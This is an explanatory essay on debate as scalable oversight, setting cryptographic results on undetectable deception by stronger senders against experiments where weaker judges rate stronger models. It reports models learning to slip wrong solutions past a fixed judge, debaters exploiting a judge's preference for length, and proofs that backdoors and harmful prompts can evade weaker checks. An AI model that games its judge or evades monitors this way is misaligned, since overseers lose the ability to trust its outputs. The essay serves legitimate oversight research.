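# Can a Stronger AI Always Deceive a Weaker Judge? Cryptographic Worst Cases and the Evidence from Debate Experiments

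## Two results that seem to conflict, and the terms needed to compare them

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than whoever is checking them. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone reads the exchange and picks a side. Two bodies of research seem to disagree about how reliable this method is when the debaters are much stronger than the judge.

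Cryptographers and complexity theorists (who study how much work a problem takes) have shown that a party with more computing power can sometimes deceive a weaker one undetectably, if certain problems are as hard as most of them believe. The stronger party can send a dishonest message that the weaker party can't tell from an honest one, because every test the weaker party has enough computing power to run gives practically the same result on both.

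Experiments with language models seem to suggest the opposite. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models debate about stories that the judge had not read. When they made the debaters better at winning the judge's approval, the judge became more accurate.

Both results can be true because the theory is about what a stronger party could do in the situation that suits it best, while the experiments measured how often answers were right over a few hundred questions. The word "stronger" is also used differently. In the theory it refers to computing power, whereas Khan and colleagues use it for debaters who have read the story and argue well.

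### Senders, judges and protocols

One question in the experiments, about a science-fiction story, is "What is Paul doing in Tangier?" The judge must choose between answer A, that Paul is on a business trip to find a source of protein, and answer B, that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists. In the story, Paul and the narrator both turn out to be visitors to Earth. Paul is doing research for a meat trust whose customers eat humanoid flesh, while the narrator works for the tourists. So A is correct, but the judge hasn't read the story and knows only what others choose to share about it.

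A *sender* communicates to influence someone else's decision. The *judge*, called the receiver in the economic literature, hears the senders and decides. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi, 2015) defines persuasion as the use of an informational advantage to affect other people's decisions. This definition fits the Tangier case well but the cryptographic case less well, because the sender in the cryptographic case may have seen nothing that the judge has not.

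In *consultancy*, a single sender argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. The experimenters run each question twice, assigning the consultant answer A in one run and answer B in the other. The judge doesn't know which run it is in. In *debate*, two senders defend opposite answers in front of the same judge. Khan and colleagues used three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time and seeing only the earlier rounds. They capped the transcript at 900 words in both protocols, so that any advantage for debate could not come from giving the judge more to read. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word.

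The Tangier debate went badly. The debater defending B attributed the narrator's line about tourists to Paul. The tool marked the line as verified because it checks only that the words occur in the story, not who speaks them. The debater defending A pointed out the mistake but kept repeating a quotation about the meat trust. A line shortly afterwards in the story, in which Paul frowns at the idea that such tourism could spoil good meat, would probably have settled the matter. The human judge chose B with 55% confidence.

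In interactive debate, the judge may ask questions between rounds. In sequential debate, one debater sees the other's latest argument before replying. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also studied *open* versions, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it would have given. Open consultancy is closer to how people ordinarily use an AI system, while assigned consultancy is closer to a bad case, in which the system is as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one.

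*Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues average the accuracy over the two assignments:

accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer + accuracy when it defends the incorrect one)

A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% when the consultant argues for the right answer and 0% when it argues for the wrong one, which averages to 50%, the same as chance. For debate, experimenters measure accuracy in matches between two copies of the same model. They compare these figures with the judge's score when it answers alone without the story and its score when it has the full story. Without the no-story score, nobody could tell whether the judge learned anything from the debate or already knew the answer.

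### Three kinds of capability

When people say that one AI system is more capable than another, they may mean at least three things, which need not go together.

An *information gap* exists when the senders have seen something that the judge has not. For example, two copies of a language model could act as senders after reading the Tangier story, while a third copy judges without having read it. All three would reason and write equally well. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the strong and weak participants in their set-up differ only in what they have seen.

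A *computational gap* exists when the senders can carry out computations that the judge cannot, even though everyone sees the same material. For example, the judge might be shown a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and asked whether the second-to-last digit of the smaller prime is even. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in the 1990s that a large quantum computer could find the primes quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023). Nobody has built one big enough. Published methods on ordinary machines would take longer than the age of the universe, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026). A sender with such a quantum computer would know the answer and a judge with a laptop would not. The sender's advantage would not depend on hidden information or eloquence.

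If that sender hands over the two primes, the judge can multiply them and check, but if it only announces "even", the judge cannot check the claim. So a computational gap does not by itself leave the judge helpless. Much depends on whether the sender supplies something the judge can check, and on whether anyone can make it do so.

*Persuasive skill* is the ability to get the judge to pick the answer one is defending, whichever answer that is. Khan and colleagues measure it by having two debaters swap sides and averaging each debater's win rates. The debater that wins more than half the time is more persuasive, and the measurement doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Two copies of one model that have both read the story can differ in this skill alone. Suppose one submits its first draft, while the other writes sixteen drafts and submits the one that a separate model rates most convincing,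 a technique called *best-of-N* sampling. The second copy will tend to win, even though it knows nothing extra and sixteen attempts won't let it factor a 617-digit number.

Persuasive skill is hard to compare with the judge's abilities because the judge doesn't argue for anything. The relevant ability in the judge is resistance to bad arguments. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, and a sender could exploit that weakness even if the judge could read the whole story.

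Experiments often mix the kinds of gap. Besides reading tasks with a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues used tasks in mathematics, logic and science where everyone sees the same question and the debaters are simply better models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose debaters that outscore the judges on standard benchmarks. They prefer this measure because it covers persuasion and other abilities as well as knowledge. That is probably more realistic, but it makes it harder to tell which gap caused an experiment to succeed or fail. It is also unclear how much a model that is better at mathematics than its judge resembles a party that can break codes, since the judge may just need a clearer explanation.

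A *debater gap* is a difference in ability between the two debaters, which is separate from the gap between the debaters and the judge. If two copies of one model argue about a story that the judge has not read, they have an advantage over the judge but none over each other. If a strong model debates a weak one before a second copy of the strong model, and all three have access to the story, the strong debater is more capable than its opponent, but neither debater has an advantage over the judge.

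Khan and colleagues ran tournaments between unequal debaters to rank them, but measured judge accuracy in matches between copies of the same debater. Their main finding is therefore about two debaters improving together, and it leaves open what happens if only the debater defending the wrong answer improves. The simplest cryptographic results have a single sender and no opponent, so consultancy is the closer comparison. In consultancy, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive senders made the judge less accurate.

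### Efficient computation, one-way functions and indistinguishable messages

Computer scientists call a computation *efficient*, or *polynomial-time*, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplying two numbers by the school method is efficient because doubling their length roughly quadruples the work. Factoring a number by trying every possible divisor is inefficient because every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

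The definition concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so an efficient method can still be useless in practice. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a factoring method that takes n¹⁰ steps for a number n bits long. RSA, an encryption system that protects much internet traffic, commonly uses 2,048-bit numbers. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 41 million years to factor one with this method.

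A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An efficient procedure can compute f(x) from x, but when someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every efficient procedure has a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. A chance is "negligible" if, as the input length n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every positive whole number k.

The standard candidate is the multiplication of two large primes. In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored a 260-digit product of this kind. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days, or more than thirteen years on a single graphics processor, and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

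Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers rely instead on problems that have resisted attack for decades, though better attacks may still be found. In November 2026 Google published a paper in which Cogentic, its system of AI agents, presents an argument for a better guarantee on factoring time than the one from 1992. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google had not yet released the files others need to check the proof by computer, and the paper does not break RSA in practice. Infobae also covers unconfirmed rumours that an AI company has found a polynomial-time method for factoring. If the rumours are true, multiplication is not a one-way function, but there are several other candidates, and the deception arguments need only one that works.

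Cryptographers can use one-way functions to build two kinds of message that differ almost completely but look the same. For example, suppose a procedure stretches 128 random bits into 1,000 bits, and we compare its output with 1,000 coin tosses. The procedure can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so anyone able to try every starting value could tell the two sources apart almost without error. If the procedure is a good one, nobody with feasible resources can do noticeably better than guessing. The two kinds of message are then *computationally indistinguishable*, meaning that for any efficient test, the probability of a "yes" differs between them by at most a negligible amount ε.

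The consequence for a judge takes one line of algebra. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct, and the sender's message is of kind X when A is correct and of kind Y when B is. The judge sees only the message. Then

judge accuracy = ½ Pr[judge picks A on X] + ½ Pr[judge picks B on Y]
= ½ + ½ (Pr[judge picks A on X] − Pr[judge picks A on Y])
≤ ½ + ε/2

A judge with limited computing power can do no better than guessing at random, however shrewd it is. This assumes that the judge has only the message to rely on. The result would be different if an opponent could tell X from Y and prove it to the judge.

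### Hard for some questions, or hard for most

A problem can be hard in two senses, which are easily confused. It is hard in the *worst case* if every efficient method fails on some instances. It is hard on *average* if efficient methods fail on typical instances picked at random from a stated distribution.

Factoring shows the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, so a solver that always answers "two times half of it" splits most of these products correctly. The same solver fails every time on products of two large primes. Factoring may well be hard in the worst case and still be easy for most numbers picked without care. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, because encryption that an attacker can break three times out of four is useless. They get this hardness by choosing a distribution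 on which the known shortcuts fail.

Judge accuracy is an average too, but over questions that people chose for other reasons. Khan and colleagues wanted questions that were difficult at a glance but had a clear answer in the text, so they kept only those answered correctly by every reader with unlimited time and by fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds. Even if a theorem proves that a stronger sender can fool any weaker judge on some questions, judges can still score very high on this set, which may contain none of those questions. A high score is also weak evidence about how judges would do on questions that a hostile sender picks.

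### Why the question matters for supervision

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of *scalable oversight*, the attempt to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Developers train language models partly by having a person or another model rate answers, then making highly rated answers more likely. If this judge repeatedly makes the same mistake, training will tend to reinforce whatever triggers it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) presents debate as a way for a weaker judge to give a stronger model more reliable ratings.

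Weaker models could soon be judging stronger ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe using the previous generation of a model to judge the next as a natural way for development to proceed. They imitated this arrangement on mathematics problems, using a small judge that stayed fixed while another model trained. When that model submitted solutions without a critic, it learned to get wrong ones past the judge. Adding a critic that argued against each solution delayed this considerably. But they had to limit the critic to short replies, because in early runs it won nearly every exchange by writing at length.

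If judges generally become more accurate as debaters improve, people can use AI systems' own abilities to help supervise them, and a wide gap in ability between judge and debater is tolerable. But if real gaps are more like the cryptographic one, accuracy could collapse when people most need it, perhaps with no visible sign. The evidence so far is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but did not consistently help weaker models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debater strength had only a small effect, which was clearer when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see than when everyone saw the same material. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and giving a judge the relevant text cannot make up for a lack of these.

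## What a single stronger sender can hide from a weaker receiver

A judge who hears only one sender has nobody to point out what that sender omitted. Economists have mostly studied this situation with a judge who reasons perfectly. Starting with that case shows what a sender can gain from controlling information alone, before we add limits on the judge's computing power.

### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

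*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time.

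The prosecutor can do better by choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, though he must by law report the full outcome. His best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, 60 then get a "guilty" report: all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, so she knows that half of these 60 people are guilty. She convicts them all, because the model assumes that she convicts when the odds are even. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

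He can't push the figure any higher, because an ideal judge's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to her belief beforehand. Adding up over all the reports she might receive,

sum of Pr(report) × Pr(guilty | report) = sum of Pr(guilty and report) = Pr(guilty) = 0.3

If the judge convicts in a share c of cases, and her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 in each, then 0.5c can be at most 0.3, so c can be at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the requirement that her beliefs average to 0.3 is the only limit rational belief places on the sender. Every spread of beliefs that meets this requirement can result from some investigation.

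All 40 of the judge's acquittals are right and so are 30 of her 60 convictions, which makes her accuracy 70%. She would have scored the same by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would under full disclosure, but the investigation doesn't make the judge any more accurate. No sender can bring her below 70% as long as she understands how he selects evidence, because she can always ignore him.

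The prosecutor's power to persuade depends on his being bound to report whatever he finds. If he could say "guilty" every time, a judge who knew this would attach no meaning to the word, as Dughmi points out, and would acquit every defendant based on her prior belief.

### Evidence that the judge cannot tell from a forgery

Now suppose that the judge has limited computing power and the prosecutor can forge. He hands over a genuine file when the defendant is guilty and a forged one when the defendant is innocent, and the two kinds of file are computationally indistinguishable. Any efficient rule she uses for reading the files then leads her to convict at practically the same rate on both. If that rate is q, then, leaving out a negligible error,

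judge accuracy = 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

If the judge knows that the prosecutor forges files this way, her best policy is to acquit everyone, because convicting more often only makes her less accurate. She is then right 70% of the time, the same as with no evidence. If she trusts the files, she convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time.

So the forgery removes information from the file, but it gives the judge a false belief only if she trusts the file more than she should. The averaging rule makes this mistake detectable in principle, because a judge who believes every file is sure of guilt in every case, when only 30% of defendants are guilty. If she later learned the truth about past cases, she could notice that something was wrong, even if she could never pick out a forged file.

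A judge can still reasonably convict on evidence she can't check if the prosecutor doesn't forge it too often. Suppose the prosecutor forges in a fraction f of innocent cases and admits innocence in the rest. A file that points to guilt then comes from a guilty defendant with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7f), which is at least one half as long as f is no more than 3/7, the same fraction as before. But the judge has to know f, which she can't learn from the file.

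Most debate and consultancy experiments have two answers, each equally likely to be correct. The algebra in the previous section showed that the judge's accuracy in that case is at most ½ + ε/2. It is also at least ½ − ε/2, because the judge's rates of picking answer A on the two kinds of message can differ by at most ε in either direction. When the messages are indistinguishable, accuracy therefore stays near 50%.

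To score clearly less than 50%, a judge has to make systematic errors. A judge who is right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time if she reversed all her verdicts, which takes almost no computation. The messages must therefore have carried information that an efficient judge could use, and she drew the wrong conclusions from it. In the extreme case, a sender always argues for the wrong answer and the judge always believes him. She scores 0%, but would score 100% if she knew that he always did this.

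A judge who guesses has an accuracy of 50%, and so does one who is completely convinced by every message, genuine or forged. The second judge is in a much worse position, because she will act on her verdicts. Experimenters can tell the two apart only if they record how confident the judge was.

Cryptographers have proved similar results about AI systems. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can tamper with it in ways no efficient test can detect. Ball and colleagues showed in 2025, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

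### Hiding bad assets in financial products

The prosecutor's indistinguishable files are invented. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) look for the same effect in financial products that people actually trade. Their work builds on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000, one car in five is worthless, and only the seller knows which. Buyers will pay at most $800 for a car picked at random. Owners of working cars will refuse that price unless they value their cars at least $200 less than buyers do. If they all refuse, only the worthless cars ("lemons") are left for sale. The $200 is called the *lemon cost*.

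Banks can reduce the lemon cost by pooling assets. In an example from the magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 mortgages fail, which happens about once in a thousand times if the failures are independent. A product of this kind is called a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, and the safer part that the bank sells is the *senior tranche*. The buyer no longer needs to know much about any one mortgage, so the bank's private knowledge matters less.

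This protection weakens when a bank sells many CDOs at once, because the bank decides which assets go into each one. Arora and colleagues sort assets into classes, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each asset in a good class fails half the time, while every asset in a lemon class fails. The seller knows which classes are lemons. Buyers can see the contents of every CDO but know only roughly how many classes are lemons.

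Suppose a product pools 400 assets, each from a different class, and pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 fail. Without lemons, about 200 assets fail, give or take 10, and the chance of more than 230 failures is about one in a thousand. If one class in a hundred is a lemon and the seller spreads the assets at random, the product gets about four lemons and the chance rises to about two in a thousand. But if the seller packs 120 lemons into it, about 260 assets fail and the product almost certainly pays nothing.

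Random failures largely cancel out, so their total varies by an amount proportional to the square root of the pool's size. A few times that many lemons, assets that are certain to fail, are enough to overwhelm the safety margin, just as a small bloc can swing an election in which everyone else votes at random. In a pool of 400, 120 lemons are 30% of the assets. In a pool of 10,000, the same manipulation takes 600 lemons, or 6%, which is much harder to spot.

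The seller therefore rigs a small share of the products and leaves the others slightly better than average. Buyers pay the same price for all of them as if he had pooled the assets at random, and he keeps whatever the assets earn beyond what the products pay out.

### Why the buyer cannot find the rigged products

To look for rigging, a buyer could draw a dot for every asset class and every product, and a line wherever a product contains an asset from a class. Random pooling scatters the lines evenly. Rigging produces a group of products and a group of classes with unusually many lines between them, which computer scientists call a *planted dense subgraph*. Such clusters hardly ever arise by chance, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group of classes and, if he found no cluster, conclude that the portfolio wasn't rigged, all without knowing which classes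 are lemons. A real buyer couldn't check every group, because 1,000 classes contain more than 10¹³⁹ different groups of 100.

A buyer can run faster tests, such as counting how many classes each pair of products has in common or counting short loops in the diagram. Arora and colleagues consider these and several more powerful methods, and choose a cluster size that none of them can detect. They then assume that no efficient method can tell a rigged diagram from a random one noticeably better than guessing. This is an average-case assumption about diagrams drawn from two stated distributions, so it covers the diagrams the seller would actually produce.

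If it is true, buyers' losses depend on the type of product. The table gives the lemon costs that Arora and colleagues derive, where n is the cost to someone who buys the assets unpooled, N is the number of classes, M is the number of products and D is the number of assets in each product. The figures after the formulas are for N = 4M and D = 400. They ignore constant factors, so they show only rough proportions.

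| Type of product | Assets pooled at random | Some products rigged |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing CDO | n × N/(M√D), or 0.2n | n × √(N/M), or 2n |
| CDO that pays less as losses mount | n × N/(MD), or 0.01n | n × √(N/(MD)), or 0.1n |
| All-or-nothing CDO built out of other CDOs | close to 0 | close to N/4, the whole promised payout |

Pooling in the all-or-nothing case was supposed to reduce the buyer's loss, but after rigging the loss is bigger than it would be without pooling. In the second row, rigging multiplies the loss by ten, but the buyer still does better than without pooling.

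A sensible buyer who has read the paper won't pay the full price, and Arora and colleagues calculate what sellers lose if buyers always assume a trap. In their numerical example, a seller with an average number of lemons values the assets he keeps at 90% of their worth in cash. He loses 6.23% of the portfolio's lemon-free value if he sells the assets unpackaged. If he sells CDOs to buyers with unlimited computing power, who can check for traps, he loses 2.34%. If he sells them to ordinary buyers who assume the worst, he loses 8.54%, nearly as much as the 9% he would lose by selling nothing. These buyers are in the position of the judge who acquits everyone. They aren't fooled, but sellers who have done nothing wrong lose money because they can't prove it. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the magazine version, concludes that either buyers overpay or they learn to distrust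 every seller.

Buyers can sometimes identify the lemons by waiting to see which assets fail. This works if every asset in a lemon class fails, but Arora and colleagues also consider overlapping failure rates, between 20% and 80% for good classes and between 50% and 80% for lemons. Half of the good classes then look just like lemons even after the failures are known. Under a related hardness assumption, they also show that buyers who notice poor returns may still be unable to find the cluster that caused them.

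The seller doesn't need a better computer than the buyer's. He can easily plant a cluster because he chooses where to put the lemons, and a buyer who had the list of lemons could count how many each product contained. The deception needs an information gap and a problem that neither side can solve. In *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, Braverman and Pasricha describe a more purely computational gap, showing that finding a fair price for options on other options can be intractable even when nobody has private information. They suggest this may be one reason financial firms spend so much on computing.

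### Objections to the financial example

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy discussed the result in *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*. A commenter, Keith Irwin, objected that the theory describes how the work grows with the number of assets but gives no running time for products of the size banks sell. Many problems that are hard in theory are manageable at the sizes people meet in practice. He added that a buyer may need only a rough price. Barak replied that the team had not studied actual products, but that the assumption is about typical instances, and that people priced these products with simple simulations that would miss a planted cluster anyway. This is a good answer to the worry about worst cases, but it doesn't settle the question of size, which someone would have to test on real portfolios.

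The theory is unlikely to be testable on past trades, because successful rigging leaves no proof and no full public record of the trades exists. Arora and colleagues think the usual explanation for the 2008 crash, that banks relied on faulty models of risk, is probably correct, and they don't claim that such rigging caused it.

Zuckerman (2010) gives the most constructive reply to Arora and colleagues in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*. He would make the seller use a fixed diagram instead of drawing his own. A regulator could impose this diagram, or an honest seller could adopt it to attract customers. It is hard to check whether an arbitrary diagram hides a cluster, but mathematicians know how to build diagrams, called *expander graphs*, that provably contain none. If each asset appears in d products, any small group of k assets in such a diagram touches nearly dk different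 products, so the seller can't crowd his lemons into a few of them. The seller still chooses which asset each dot represents, but Zuckerman proves that even the most harmful choice changes the total value of the products only slightly. The buyer just has to check that the seller used the agreed diagram.

Zuckerman notes that if the seller shuffled the assets by a public rule, such as one based on the time of day, he could try many different times of day and pick the most profitable shuffle. The fixed diagram gives him no such choice. The buyer is no cleverer than before and the seller knows just as much, so the seller's earlier advantage came partly from being free to choose the form of his message.

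### How secure the hardness assumptions are

Any one-way function would be enough to produce the indistinguishable files in the prosecutor example. The CDO argument depends on the hardness of one particular problem. *Technical Perspective* warns that this assumption is less standard than P ≠ NP and may be false.

The closest well-studied problem is *planted clique*. In an example with a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone will have about 40 members. If somebody secretly introduces 100 people to one another, an exhaustive search would find them, because their group is much larger than chance would be expected to produce. But no known efficient method finds the group unless its size is at least on the order of the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

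Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, improved the methods that work at that scale. The best earlier nearly-linear-time method could find groups of about 0.61√n. If a common conjecture about matrix multiplication holds, one of the new methods can find groups of about 0.33√n at a similar speed, which in the example means roughly 330 people instead of 610. After decades of work, there is still no known fast method for finding groups that are small compared with √n, and Kunisky and Mao report that researchers still widely believe this problem is hard.

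Another result from 2026 weakens some of the evidence for this belief. Researchers often judge whether a hidden pattern can be found by asking whether simple formulas, called low-degree polynomials, can detect it. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses this approach to argue that locating a planted dense subgraph can take far more than polynomial time. Three months later, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) gave a family of patterns that low-degree polynomials miss completely but a simple test finds very quickly. These patterns were specially built, and the result does not give a fast way to find planted cliques or dense subgraphs. But the failure of low-degree polynomials is no longer general evidence that a problem is hard, so people who rely on it need a reason to think their problem differs from the counterexample.

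AI systems found a good deal of new mathematics in 2026, so decades of failed human attempts to refute an assumption are now weaker evidence that it holds. No AI-assisted refutation of the planted clique or planted dense subgraph assumptions is known. The hardness of factoring is in more doubt, as the previous section described, but large keys still can't be broken in practice.

### Protocols that let a weak judge check a stronger sender

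The field that shows how to hide things from a weak judge also gives her a way to check claims she could never work out alone. In an *interactive proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, a weak verifier questions an untrusted prover who may have unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but any prover has at most a tiny probability of convincing her of a false one.

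For example, suppose the prover claims that two large network diagrams are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. No known efficient method settles every such question. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one she started from. If the diagrams differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled copy carries no information about her choice, so the prover can only guess. After 20 rounds, the chance that a false claim has passed every round is less than one in a million.

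In this exchange the stronger party is the one who can't tell two messages apart, and more computing power would not help. The guarantee doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, but it requires the verifier to set the questions and keep her coin tosses secret. The prosecutor and the CDO seller, by contrast, designed the evidence themselves.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by several others, that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking that a diagram contains no dense cluster is one of these problems. Barak says that nobody knows a short certificate for this, but a CDO seller with almost unlimited computing power could prove it to an ordinary buyer through a series of questions and answers. A real bank lacks the computing power to do so, so in this case the buyer would be better off with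 a much stronger sender.

A larger gap in computing power is therefore not always worse for the judge. But interactive proofs need a claim with an exact mathematical definition, and nobody knows how to write "Paul is in Tangier to find a source of protein", or most of the questions people want to ask an AI system, in that form. The judge must also be able to make the sender follow the protocol. If the sender refuses to answer questions, the judge is left with her prior belief.

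Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, instead uses cryptography to hold a sender to a promise. In Azar's example, a regulator announces a partly random rule for publishing bank stress test results, to discipline weak banks without starting a panic. After seeing an unfavourable result, the regulator would be tempted to withhold it. A certificate that each published result followed the rule doesn't prevent this, because the regulator could draw several results and publish only a favourable one.

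Azar prevents the regulator from seeing the result before the public does by having the two sides run a *secure two-party computation*, a joint calculation in which each side learns only its own output. The regulator learns the bank's condition, and the depositors receive the randomly drawn result with proof that it followed the announced rule. In one version, the regulator can still withdraw after seeing the bank's condition, but only publicly and before the draw. Azar proves that any protocol with these properties can be used to build secure two-party computation in general, so cryptography of this strength is unavoidable here. Its security can rest on the difficulty of factoring or of several other problems, including lattice problems that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers, so a fast factoring method would rule out only some of the options.

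Azar's protocol guarantees that the sender follows the rule, but auditors must still verify that the information going in is true, and the rule may still be bad for the judge. If the prosecutor used the protocol to commit to his favourite investigation, the judge could be certain that he had reported honestly, but she would still be right only 70% of the time.

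## What changes when a second debater can answer the first

A second sender can help a judge who would otherwise have to guess. Suppose a judge must decide whether a 1,000-bit string came from coin tosses (answer A) or from the first section's procedure for stretching 128 random bits (answer B). With an ordinary computer, the judge can do little better than guess.

A second debater now defends B and can try all 2¹²⁸ starting values. If B is correct, this debater finds the starting value and shows it to the judge, who runs the procedure and gets the same string. If A is correct, almost certainly no starting value works, because the procedure can produce only a tiny fraction of all 1,000-bit strings. The judge can therefore pick B when shown a starting value that works and A otherwise, and will almost never be wrong.

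This works only because the debater has far more computing power than the judge. Otherwise it couldn't find the starting value either, and the judge would still have to guess. An opponent helps if it can find evidence against a false claim and the evidence is short enough for the judge to check. Much of the theory of debate is about which questions meet these two conditions.

### Refereed games

Computer scientists call this kind of contest a *refereed game*. Two players with great computing power argue for opposite answers before a referee who has little but applies the rules reliably. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 1988 in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*. In their version, the referee consults an all-powerful adviser over lines that an attacker can tamper with, though some messages get through intact. For the referee, this is much like hearing one honest adviser and one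 liar without knowing which is which.

According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that one round of such a game is enough to decide every problem in a large class called PSPACE, if the referee can question each player privately. Many rounds are enough for every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. These results assume that the player with the right answer follows the rules, though the referee doesn't know which player that is. Kol and Raz suggest that a customer could send the same computation to two competing cloud providers and get the right answer as long as one of them was reliable.

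### How alternating moves settle any problem in PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules limit the number of moves. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The University of Washington's *Lecture 29* compares NP to solitaire and PSPACE to chess, because problems in PSPACE often involve an opponent who responds to each move.

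*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this theory to supervising AI. In one of its examples, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If both debaters always choose their best argument, the judge only needs to settle the last point, rather than compare every feature of every destination.

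For the mathematical version, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an efficient procedure H. It reads the question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, then accepts or rejects Alice's answer. Alice can force a win if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H accepts (q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

They prove that every problem in PSPACE has an H for which Alice, arguing for yes, can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The number of moves grows only polynomially with the length of the question.

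Repeated halving makes this possible. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, where the true number is 41,538. If she gives that number, her count for the upper half must be one too high. If she says 41,539 instead, her count for the lower half is wrong. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge tests.

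The same method works for any computation with limited memory. A memory of m bits can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so a computation that finishes must do so within 2ᵐ steps, because returning to an earlier state would make it loop forever. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and after m rounds there is one step left for H to check. If the answer is yes, Alice can win by telling the truth. If it is no, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob can pick that half. Debates of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE, since a computer could play through every possible debate one after another, reusing the same memory. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) traces the link between PSPACE and such games to a 1981 paper by Chandra and others.

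### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes optimal play. For a computation with 100 bits of memory, optimal play could require knowing the memory's contents after 2⁹⁹ steps, more steps than any computer could run. Irving and colleagues give both debaters unlimited computing power, but the guarantee depends specifically on the debater with the correct answer having it. If Alice is lying and Bob can't work out the true midpoint, he has to guess which half to dispute. Alice can leave exactly one half false in each round, so he would have to guess right 100 times in a row.

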